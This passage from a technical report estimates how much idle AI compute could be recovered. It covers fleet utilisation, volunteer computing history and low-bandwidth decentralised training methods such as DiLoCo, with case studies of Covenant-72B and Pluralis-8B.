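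Average GPU utilisation rose from between 13.3% and 33.9%, depending on the model, to 48.1%, which is much less than a 5.6-fold increase. At 13.3%, the original 1,192 GPUs would have been busy for as many hours as 159 GPUs running constantly, compared with 102 afterwards. The same service therefore seems to have needed fewer busy hours, a gain that utilisation does not measure. The reason may be that requests that wait a moment can be answered together in a batch.

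For Alibaba as a whole, the gain would be far smaller than 5.6-fold, because the rarely used models held about 5,300 GPUs. Saving 82% of these would free about 4,400, or 15% of the company's fleet, and could give its popular models 18% more computing power. *SageServe* (2025) suggests a gain of similar size for a more general service. Its software forecasts demand for Microsoft's models and moves copies of them between regions. On a week of more than ten million recorded requests, it needed 25% fewer GPU-hours, so the same chips could do a third more work.

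### Why some idleness is needed

A service that keeps its chips busy all the time will make its users wait. Suppose requests arrive at random at a single server, and measure time in units of the average time it takes to serve one. Let b be the share of time in which the server is busy. A new request finds L requests in the system on average, and each needs one unit of time, so the request waits W = L. The average number in the system also equals the arrival rate, which is b in these units, times the time that each request spends there, which is W + 1. Therefore W = b(W + 1), and

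W = b / (1 − b).

(The formula is exact if service times follow an exponential distribution, in which case a request already being served still needs one full unit on average.)

The mean wait is 1 service time when the server is busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% gets an eighth more work out of the server but more than doubles the wait. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

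Large fleets can run closer to full capacity. If ten servers share one queue and are busy 90% of the time, the mean wait is only about 0.67 service times, because a request waits only when all ten are busy. This is another reason to pool chips instead of reserving some for each model. Pooling helps less when users all arrive at once, for example at the start of the working day. Xiang and colleagues kept more GPUs than the minimum to handle such peaks and survive failures, which partly explains why utilisation stayed below 50%.

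An owner can fill much of the capacity it reserves for users' requests with work that tolerates interruption, such as experiments or overnight processing. Users' requests still get a chip quickly if the other work can be cleared off it within seconds. Little of the reserve then sits idle, as long as there is enough interruptible work to fill it.

### How much frontier developers could recover

The companies that build the most capable models probably have less idle capacity than these studies suggest. University clusters run many short tests and interactive sessions, and Lei and colleagues warn that their results do not represent industrial fleets. The Ant Group researchers chose services that received at most one request every 20 seconds on a reference day. Frontier developers serve a few models to a huge number of people, so they can more easily keep chips busy with large batches.

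Large training runs leave few gaps for another job, because one job holds all the chips for weeks. Frontier developers publish little about how well they use their fleets, but the training runs in the previous section give some idea. Meta's Llama 3 run was productive over 90% of the time, and ByteDance lost 10.4% of its chip-hours to slow machines and uneven work. A company that had both losses and eliminated them would get about 1.24 times as much effective compute. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two companies, and it leaves out that chips may work at a low rate even when nothing is wrong.

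A fast-growing company also has many chips that are not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation, with a range of 55% to 88%. The rest were waiting for installation, so better scheduling could not have used them.

### Moving compute between research and customers

A developer can also give its research more compute by diverting some from serving customers. This can speed up the development of new models, though it does not raise the company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. R&D's share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI.

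The table shows what OpenAI would gain and lose by moving part of its fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, assuming an even split. The last column shows what renting the same capacity for a year would cost at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour, a range Epoch AI derives from August 2025 prices.

| Share of fleet moved to R&D | R&D compute | Compute for customers | Yearly cost of renting the same capacity |
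|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +10% | −10% | $1.0–1.2 billion |
| 10% | +20% | −20% | $2.0–2.4 billion |
| 25% | +50% | −50% | $5.0–6.1 billion |
| 50% | +100% | −100% | $9.9–12.2 billion |

Even if OpenAI stopped serving customers, its R&D compute would only double. Its whole fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, so that doubling would equal about half a year of growth at that pace, and the company would have no product revenue to pay for more compute.

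Smaller moves could also be expensive. If the chips that serve customers are busy 80% of the time, taking away a fifth of them makes the rest busy 100% of the time, and the queue grows without limit. OpenAI would have to turn people away, limit their use or give them a smaller model. The lost revenue would probably exceed the rental cost in the table, since a company that sells inference at a profit earns more from a chip than it pays for it.

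Lending chips only when customers do not need them avoids most of this cost. If compute is split evenly between inference and R&D, lending an average of 1% of inference capacity raises R&D compute by 1%. If OpenAI could lend 38%, the upper bound for Ant Group's quiet services, its R&D would have 38% more compute. A busy service could probably lend much less, although lower demand at night would free some capacity every day.

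A single training run could grow proportionally much more than R&D as a whole. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* concludes that most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work. If the final run used a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute, equal to a tenth of its fleet, moving another tenth of the fleet to that run would double its compute. The company could take those chips from its own experiments instead of its customers, but it would learn less about how to train the next model.

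The limits are similar at other companies. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so moving the rest to R&D would less than double its R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates, partly from guesswork, that Google DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running AI chips and Meta's AI lab about 52% of Meta's. Giving each lab all of its parent company's chips would therefore roughly double its compute for R&D and inference combined. Google would have to take the chips from cloud customers and its other products, and Meta from the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

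A developer may also lack control over some of the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and these services accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. The developers may be unable to use this capacity for research, even when it is idle.

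## Gathering idle machines from many owners

A program that already uses all the capacity of its owner's machines can still raise N by running on other people's. But those people can take their machines back at any moment, the hardware varies, and some machines return wrong answers.

### Worm programs and Condor

Around 1980, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had over 100 Altos, early personal computers connected by an office network. Many were idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) described software that spread a computation over these idle machines.

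A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different Alto. To find a free machine, a segment queried each network address in order. Unused Altos ran a memory test program, which replied that the machine was idle. The segment then sent the Alto a request to restart over the network, followed by a copy of the worm. It could not take over a machine that was running something else. When a segment finished, it reloaded the memory test, which made the machine available again. The worms contained no software for writing to a local disk, so owners did not have to worry about their files.

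The segments regularly sent one another status messages. If one stopped sending them, the others treated it as lost, and one of them looked for a replacement. With n segments, each round took n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments but 9,900 for a hundred. To limit this traffic, large jobs could use many small worms instead of one large one. In one animation program, a controlling machine gathered helpers through worms of three segments each and gave every helper a frame to draw.

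One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Every machine that loaded it crashed, so the worm was still short of a segment and moved on to the next machine. The researchers stopped all the segments with an emergency message they had built in, but by then 100 machines had crashed.

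A break in the network could also make a worm grow. Each half would treat the other as failed and replace it, so the worm had twice as many segments when the connection returned. Shoch and Hupp added a separate program that monitored worms for unusual growth and could shut them down. After the test period, some worms ran for weeks without a fault.

Condor, a system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made it routine to borrow idle machines. Litzkow and Livny's *Experience With The Condor Distributed Batch System* describes its use on over 200 workstations. Condor treated a machine as idle when its processor had little to do and nobody had touched the keyboard or mouse for 15 minutes. A central manager assigned the machine to a waiting user, favoring people who had recently received little computing time. When the owner came back, Condor stopped the job and could move it to another machine,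 where it resumed from a checkpoint.

Condor raised the average share of machines in use from 30% to 57% across about 70 of the workstations. More would have been busy if the queue had always held enough jobs. Over 90 weeks, Condor delivered 6,000 days of computing, about as much as ten workstations running continuously.

*Condor and the Grid* (Thain, Tannenbaum and Livny, 2003) reports that Condor's developers learned early that owners quickly withdrew if they suffered any inconvenience. The developers decided that owners had to keep control of their machines no matter what. Only about 5 of the 200 owners refused to take part, but those who joined were lending machines to colleagues in their own department.

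### How volunteer computing works

Volunteer computing runs scientific research on home computers lent by members of the public. Most projects use BOINC, free software developed at the University of California, Berkeley, and described in *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019). The project's server divides the research into jobs, or work units, which ideally take about an hour each, and sends larger jobs to faster machines. The volunteer's computer downloads a job, runs it at the lowest priority so that the owner's programs come first, and uploads the result.

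Every job has a deadline, often a few weeks away. If the result has not arrived by then, the server sends the job to someone else. A short deadline gets results sooner but rules out slow machines, so it can delay the work.

The server also has to detect wrong answers, which come from faulty hardware and sometimes from cheating. The basic method is to run each job on two computers, and on a third if the answers disagree. Running every job twice halved SETI@home's useful output. BOINC can avoid most of that loss by recording each machine's results and checking reliable machines only occasionally. If SETI@home had repeated one job in 20 instead of every job, Anderson and Fedak's estimate of the usable share of its hardware would have risen from 28% to about 53%.

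Comparing answers is harder for physical simulations, because tiny differences in how processors round numbers can grow until two correct results differ widely. BOINC can send both copies of such a job to computers of the same type, which should produce identical output.

Volunteers earn credit, a score shown on public leader boards, for results that pass the check. This gives some of them a reason to cheat. In a search for prime numbers, for example, almost every answer is "not prime", so a cheat could return that answer without doing any work. The project can prevent this by also asking for numbers that appear only in the middle of the calculation.

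Volunteers have to trust the project as well. BOINC's developers advise projects to digitally sign each program on a computer that never connects to a network. Someone who breaks into the project's server then cannot use it to run malicious software on volunteers' machines.

Machines constantly leave. In Anderson and Fedak's data, a computer stayed with SETI@home for 91 days on average. To keep 332,000 machines active at that rate, the project needed about 3,600 new ones a day. (The average leaves out machines that were still active, so the real number was probably lower.)

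SETI@home suited this system because its jobs were independent and needed only about 25 kilobytes of data per hour of computing. *SETI@home* (2025) reports that several hundred thousand home computers picked out 12 billion brief signals from the telescope recordings. Further analysis grouped them into about 20 million candidates.

Volunteer computing used to be much cheaper for scientists than renting computers, but renting can now cost less for work that tolerates low precision, as most AI work does. Anderson puts the cost of running a large volunteer project at about $100,000 a year for roughly one petaFLOP/s, compared with $42 million for the same speed on Amazon's cloud. That cloud price assumes ordinary processors. Three H100s running at a third of their 16-bit peak would match that speed for $34,000 to $42,000 a year at the August 2025 rental prices used in the previous section.

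Few owners contribute their idle machines. In 2006, Anderson and Fedak estimated that about 0.1% of the world's billion PCs took part, and they thought the share could grow ten- or a hundredfold. Anderson later counted 700,000 active devices, with a combined speed of 93 petaFLOP/s, when the world had over two billion PCs. That is a share of about 0.035%, although the two counts may not cover the same projects.

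### Folding@home

Folding@home, which began in 2000, simulates how proteins move so that researchers can understand diseases and design drugs. A simulation advances in tiny steps, each depending on the one before, and simulating the folding of even a small protein could have taken a single computer thousands of years.

The project's researchers found a way to divide this serial problem into many short simulations that start from different shapes of the protein and run independently. They group similar shapes into states, count how often the simulations pass from one state to another, and turn the counts into transition probabilities. From these they calculate the share of time the protein spends in each state, including rare ones, even though no machine has simulated the whole process. Each short simulation is a work unit that takes between tens of minutes and a few days, and the volunteer's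 machine contacts the server only at the beginning and the end.

When Covid-19 spread in 2020, the project turned to the virus's proteins. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of active devices rose from about 30,000 to over a million in less than three months, and that the project's computing power grew about 100-fold. Volunteers' devices simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of protein movement, when a typical dataset covered a few millionths of a second. The simulations revealed over 50 hidden pockets that drugs might target.

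The figure most often given for Folding@home's peak is 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) dates it to April 2020 and attributes it to over 700,000 volunteers. Zimmerman and colleagues give a peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, from about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores. Some of the difference is probably because they counted the devices that took part within three days, while the project's website uses a longer period.

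In their unit, each graphics card counts as 3.53 trillion operations per second, although the card itself performs 1.67 trillion. Without this conversion, the total would be about 0.5 × 10¹⁸. But the researchers deliberately assumed slow cards, and a good 2014 model was three times as fast. The true peak could be several times lower than 2.43 × 10¹⁸, but even the cautious estimate was five times the peak speed of Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

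### Paying the owners

A pandemic gave Folding@home an unusually good cause. A network without such a cause can pay people for the use of their machines. The payment has to exceed the cost of electricity and whatever else the machine could earn. The owner of an H100 could rent it out at the market price, so a network will get it for less only when nobody else wants to rent it.

Bitcoin gives an idea of how much equipment payment can attract. Its miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards a correct guess with new coins. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) values their equipment at about $30 billion. The estimate starts from a mining company's costs for one exahash per second (a billion billion guesses):

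- The machines cost $18.9 million.
- They draw 15 megawatts, and the buildings and power supply cost $750,000 per megawatt, or about $11 million.

This comes to $30 million per exahash. The whole network ran at about 943 exahashes per second, which gives $28 billion.

Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, because their chips can only make these guesses. The comparison is about money, in that $30 billion would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt. Bitcoin is also a poor guide to idle capacity, because miners mostly bought their machines to mine. A paid AI network that grew the same way would raise N largely by adding newly manufactured chips.

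Bitcoin's work is also much easier to check. Anyone can verify a correct guess almost instantly, whereas checking an AI calculation may require redoing much of it.

### How much computing power exists, and who owns it

In January 2026, Epoch AI's database of chip sales put the world's AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). These figures rest on company accounts and analysts' estimates because manufacturers often do not publish exact sales. Epoch AI's newer *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

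Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. That leaves about 24%, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, for everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and AI developers such as xAI.

Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s equals 2,430 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. That is about 0.015% of this stock, which comes to 1.57 × 10²² FLOP/s using Epoch AI's December 2025 figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents. However, the H100 speed is for 16-bit numbers, while the graphics card speeds that Zimmerman and colleagues give are for 32-bit numbers. An H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed, so Folding@home's share would be over ten times larger on its own work.

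Information on consumer graphics cards is much worse. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated the combined speed of all graphics chips and Google's AI chips at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, mostly for 32-bit numbers. AI Impacts multiplied each year's spending on graphics chips by the speed a dollar bought that year, then subtracted chips that had probably failed. It had little data on how long chips last, and its estimates range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The estimate is over three years old and does not separate home computers from data centres.

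Anderson instead multiplied two billion PCs by the speed of a current model, which gave 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This probably overstated the total at the time, because many PCs were older, but the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude.

### From the total stock to usable capacity

A network can use only a small share of these chips. Each needs enough memory, a willing owner, idle time and an adequate connection, and even then it loses some of its speed. The table gives a rough calculation for both groups, using the AI Impacts figure for consumer cards, which includes some data-centre chips.

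| | AI chips in data centres | Consumer graphics cards |
|---|---|---|
| Total speed (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Enough memory | 100% | 20% |
| Owner willing | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Time free | 40% | 60% |
| Connection adequate | 90% | 50% |
| Efficiency kept | 30% | 30% |
| Usable speed (FLOP/s) | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

Some of the percentages are based on measurements. The 0.1% is the share of PCs that took part in volunteer computing in 2006, and the 60% is Anderson's figure for the share of time a desktop computer is available. The 40% is close to the most Ant Group could have lent from its quiet services. For efficiency, the table uses the 30% that Epoch AI assumes for training in a frontier data centre, which is generous for scattered machines. The figures for memory and connections are guesses. The 2.9% assumes that the five largest owners lend nothing and everyone else lends a tenth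 of their chips, which is also a guess.

Data-centre chips provide the equivalent of 63,000 H100s at full speed, or 0.3% of the stock. Consumer cards add the equivalent of only 72 H100s. The most uncertain factor for consumer cards is their owners' willingness to take part. Anderson cites studies in which 5% to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing take part. If 5% of all owners joined, the usable speed of consumer cards would rise fiftyfold to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, still much less than data-centre chips provide.

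Network operators who want AI computing power should therefore look for underused data-centre chips before recruiting home users. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, reached an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in late 2025. That is 13 times the table's estimate for consumer cards, so Templar probably relies on more powerful machines.

The usable capacity also depends on the job. Volunteers in the MLC@Home project trained many small, unrelated AI models. Diskin and colleagues note that this suits slow, unreliable household connections better than training a single large model does.

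### How far such networks could grow

Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin to estimate how large decentralised training could become. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer training runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute to train a model.

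The range looks too high when measured from Templar. Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times Templar's speed, and a gigawatt data centre is about 400 times as fast as Templar, so the same two comparisons give a range of roughly 3 to 400. Even the 3 may be too high, because Templar's speed is what it achieves in practice, whereas Folding@home's is an estimate of what its devices could do. At 30% utilisation, Folding@home would have been slightly slower than Templar.

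The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest runs by leading developers. Decentralised runs started far behind, however, and at the end of 2025 they still used about a thousandth as much compute. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, they would catch up in five and a half years, in 2031.

Decentralised runs would probably exhaust the available machines before then. Epoch AI expects the room for growth to last three to six years, but if the runs grow 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and even a 5,000-fold increase takes only 2.8. After that, they could grow only as fast as their developers found new machines.

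The companies with the most chips have little reason to contribute them, because they can afford data centres that train models more efficiently than scattered machines. Epoch AI therefore expects decentralised training to remain the work of smaller companies and doubts that it will reach the frontier this decade. It considers the technical obstacles less serious, although methods that cope with slow connections make training somewhat less efficient.

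## Training one model over slow connections

Scattered machines can train a single large model only if they spend most of their time computing instead of exchanging data. With the standard method and ordinary internet connections, they would spend almost none of it computing. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on machines that upload 60 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home connection. After every step, each machine has to send its gradients and receive the combined ones. At 32 bits per parameter, this takes

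2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last over 5,000 years. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, assume that the arithmetic in one step of such a model takes 20 seconds. The chips would therefore be computing 0.003% of the time.

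To avoid this, machines can exchange data less often or send less each time, and they can keep computing while the data travels.

### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets machines train separately for many steps between exchanges. Each participant is a group of chips with fast internal links, such as a server or a whole data centre, and holds a full copy of the model, called a replica. A round of training has five steps:

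1. All replicas start from the same shared weights.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with and sends the difference to the others.
4. The network averages the differences.
5. An outer update changes the shared weights by an amount based on this average, and every replica loads the result.

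Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two replicas change it to 0.90 and 0.94. Simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.92, a drop of 0.08. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.08 as a gradient. It adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, and multiplies the total by a fixed step size. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, it will usually end up below 0.92. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives much better models than simple averaging.

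Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, exchanging every 500 steps would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the total time they take from 5,300 years to 11 years.

The price is that the replicas drift apart, because each follows its own data. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer intervals made the models slightly worse, though the effect was weaker for larger models. (Exchanging after every single step gave the worst results of all.)

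DiLoCo alone still needs too much bandwidth for home connections. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needed 1.7 gigabits per second, 28 times the home connection's speed.

### Sending less, and sending it in the background

Quantisation rounds the changes to fewer bits before sending them. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 makes each exchange a quarter as long, and rounding to 4 bits makes it an eighth as long. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo with 8-bit changes to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Rounding makes every change slightly wrong, so it can slow training. Some researchers have tried using a single bit per change, but Epoch AI says they have yet to show that this works at scale.

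Another method is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 to identify which of the 4,096 weights it belongs to. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Positions make up six sevenths of the data sent. A more compact code could reduce each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it took too much extra work.

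Sending 64 changes out of 4,096 leaves out over 98% of them. Error feedback saves what was left out and adds it to the changes in the next round. Suppose a weight changes by 0.01 in every round, but only changes above 0.03 are sent. Without error feedback, the weight would never change in the shared model. If each participant carries over 95% of what it has not yet sent, as in Covenant-72B, the total grows from 0.01 to 0.0195, 0.0285 and 0.0371, and the participant sends it in the fourth round. Each participant needs memory to store an extra number for every weight, and some changes arrive several rounds late.

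The machines can also overlap communication with computing. In a version called Streaming DiLoCo, they divide the weights into fragments and exchange one fragment at a time while training continues. This spreads the same total amount of data over time and avoids waiting, but the averages are a few steps out of date when they arrive. INTELLECT-1's participants typically computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7. If they had kept computing during the exchanges, they would have done 18% more work in the same time.

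The table shows how long the exchanges in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take with these methods.

| Method | Time per exchange | Number of exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years |
| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 8.3 days | 470 | 11 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 1 day | 470 | 1.3 years |
| Every 500 steps, 146-fold compression | 82 minutes | 470 | 27 days |

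The last row is optimistic. It assumes that machines exchange data every 500 steps, but Covenant-72B's participants did so every 30, and combining both savings might damage the training. The calculation also assumes each machine downloads only one set of changes. In Covenant-72B, each participant downloads the changes of all the others, so download time grows with the number of participants.

### Splitting the model by layers

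DiLoCo requires each participant to have enough memory for a full copy of the model. At 16 bits each, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes, almost twice the memory of an H100. Training needs several times more for gradients and other data, so a home computer could not take part on its own.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only a few successive layers, so no machine has to hold the whole model. Each machine runs its layers on the output of the previous machine and sends the result to the next. In the backward pass, gradients travel through the same machines in reverse order. These transfers happen for every piece of text, so they can slow training as much as exchanging weights does.

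*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research used this method to train Pluralis-8B. The model represents each token with 5,120 numbers. For a text of 4,096 tokens at 32 bits per number, a machine would have to send 671 megabits to the next one, which takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits per second. Avraham and colleagues designed the layers so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the rest exactly, which cuts the transfer to about 34 milliseconds. However, this design restricts what the layers can compute. The model has 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, whereas an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion.

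Slow connections are less of a problem for larger models trained this way. If a model's width (the number of values representing each token) doubles, each machine has twice as much data to send. But the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so the arithmetic quadruples. The machine has four times as long to send twice the data, so it needs only half the bandwidth. A fixed delay also takes up a smaller share of each step.

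This advantage depends on using chips of the same speed with more work for each of them. Developers usually use more chips for a larger model, and with DiLoCo this can reverse the effect. Epoch AI considers a model n times as large, trained on n times as much data in the same period. It needs n² times as much computing power. The efficient batch size grows as n^0.3, so the computing time between exchanges changes by a factor of

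n × n^0.3 / n² = 1/n^0.7,

while the exchange takes n times as long. With INTELLECT-1's 38 minutes of computing and 7 of communication, overlapping could hide the exchange as long as 38/n^0.7 is at least 7n. This allows a model about 2.7 times as large. For anything larger, the participants would need faster connections, stronger compression or longer intervals between exchanges.

### How much efficiency extra replicas cost

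DiLoCo would become less efficient with more replicas even if communication took no time. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas that exchanged data every 30 steps. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter in total, regardless of the number of replicas. They tuned the batch size and step sizes for each case and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text.

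Closing even these small differences in loss would take a lot of compute. In these experiments, loss fell in proportion to model size raised to about the power −0.096. Training compute grows with the square of model size, because larger models are also trained on more data, so loss fell in proportion to compute raised to only the power −0.048. A model with a 2% higher loss would therefore need about 1.5 times as much compute to catch up (1.02^(1/0.048)).

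| Model size | Increase in loss from 1 to 8 replicas | Compute needed to make up for it | Extrapolation to 10,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4.0% | 2.3 times | 37 times |
| 550 million | 2.0% | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 2.4 billion | 1.5% | 1.35 times | 4 times |

Epoch AI extrapolates to 10,000 replicas by applying the penalty of 1.5 to each eightfold increase. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6, so 10,000 machines would do the useful work of only about 1,700. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the size of the model. The experiments never used more than eight replicas, so the true penalty for thousands of them could be much lower or higher.

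It is also unclear how far the penalty falls as models grow. Charles and colleagues trained two larger models with up to four replicas, this time with predicted settings instead of tuned ones. With four replicas, the loss was 0.18% higher than in ordinary training for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.29% higher for the 10-billion-parameter one, so the gap did not shrink further. With two replicas, both models had slightly lower loss than in ordinary training. A few large participants therefore lose little efficiency, but there is much less evidence about thousands of small ones.

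### Covenant-72B

The company Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants didn't need permission to join, but they did need at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. At least 70 participants contributed during the run. Each round combined changes from at most 20 of them, and from 16.9 on average.

The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, before each exchange. They uploaded their compressed changes to online storage and downloaded one another's. To guard against faulty or dishonest work, a validator tested whether a participant's changes improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helps catch people who copy someone else's changes. The network used a blockchain to coordinate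 and reward participants.

Fewer people took part in the training than planned, so the run needed more steps to reach its target number of tokens. As a result, the developers had to hold the inner step size constant for 13,500 steps before lowering it further. Progress stalled late in the run, and reducing the size of the outer update helped.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. But the connection limits they give, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, are too slow for that. Even with 146-fold compression, each participant has to upload about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the changes from 19 other participants would take another ten minutes, and the chips would be computing only about 62% of the time. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the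 download would take 75 seconds, close to the reported time. The limits may therefore have been reported in the wrong units, in which case the run relied on connections of several gigabits per second, which few homes have.

On seven standard tests, Covenant-72B scored 69.6% on average, compared with 71.3% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B did better on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and on one of two science tests, but worse on the other five tests. Its training used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over half as much as Llama 2 70B's. This difference does not show that its training method was more efficient, because Covenant-72B also had better data and three more years of research to draw on. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences in scores to data and training recipes.

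The comparison at least shows that heavy compression does not ruin a large model. Some other decentralised runs have done worse. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested averaged 49%. Llama 2 7B reached 61% with less than a third of the compute.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B was trained on much smaller machines. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 contributor machines helped train it on 500 billion tokens. Most had consumer graphics cards, although contributors could also use one data-centre card, the L40S. Each machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

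The run admitted about 60 contributors at a time, so the 330 machines were never all connected together. Pluralis set this limit because too many copies of the same layers can drift apart and slow the training. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps.

The developers split the model into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each. Small coordinating programs sent each text through one machine per stage and gave faster machines more work. To keep the copies similar, the machines averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps.

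The averaging ran in the background while each machine kept training. When an average arrived, the machine subtracted the weights it had sent from the average and added the difference to its current weights. Replacing its current weights with the average would have erased the progress it had made in the meantime. For example, if a machine sent a weight of 1.00, reduced it to 0.98 while waiting and then received an average of 0.96, it would add -0.04 and set the weight to 0.94.

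The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. With 8.6 billion parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this is

6 × 8.6 billion × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

If an H100 runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the whole network matched about 22 H100s. The network performed about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP over 40 days.

Avraham and colleagues report that the network training Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically have performed, 63% of the figure for H100s training a similar model in a data centre. Machines in the middle stages typically spent 276 milliseconds computing on each text and 139 milliseconds waiting for data, but the waits varied a lot between machines.

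The 63% measures how well the network used its chips, not how good the model was. To check quality, the researchers repeated part of the training on a reliable cluster. The loss was slightly lower there, so the unreliable machines seem to have done little harm. But that run used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, so it cannot show how much these methods reduced the model's quality.

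The contributors provided less than 70% of the network's rated speed, and Pluralis supplied the rest. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which accounted for 30%, and kept four machines in each of the other stages.

Both reports come from the networks' builders, who have an interest in showing that their methods work. Covenant AI has published its model, so others can check the test scores. The efficiency figures are harder to verify because they depend on records from the training runs.

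### Joining one owner's data centres

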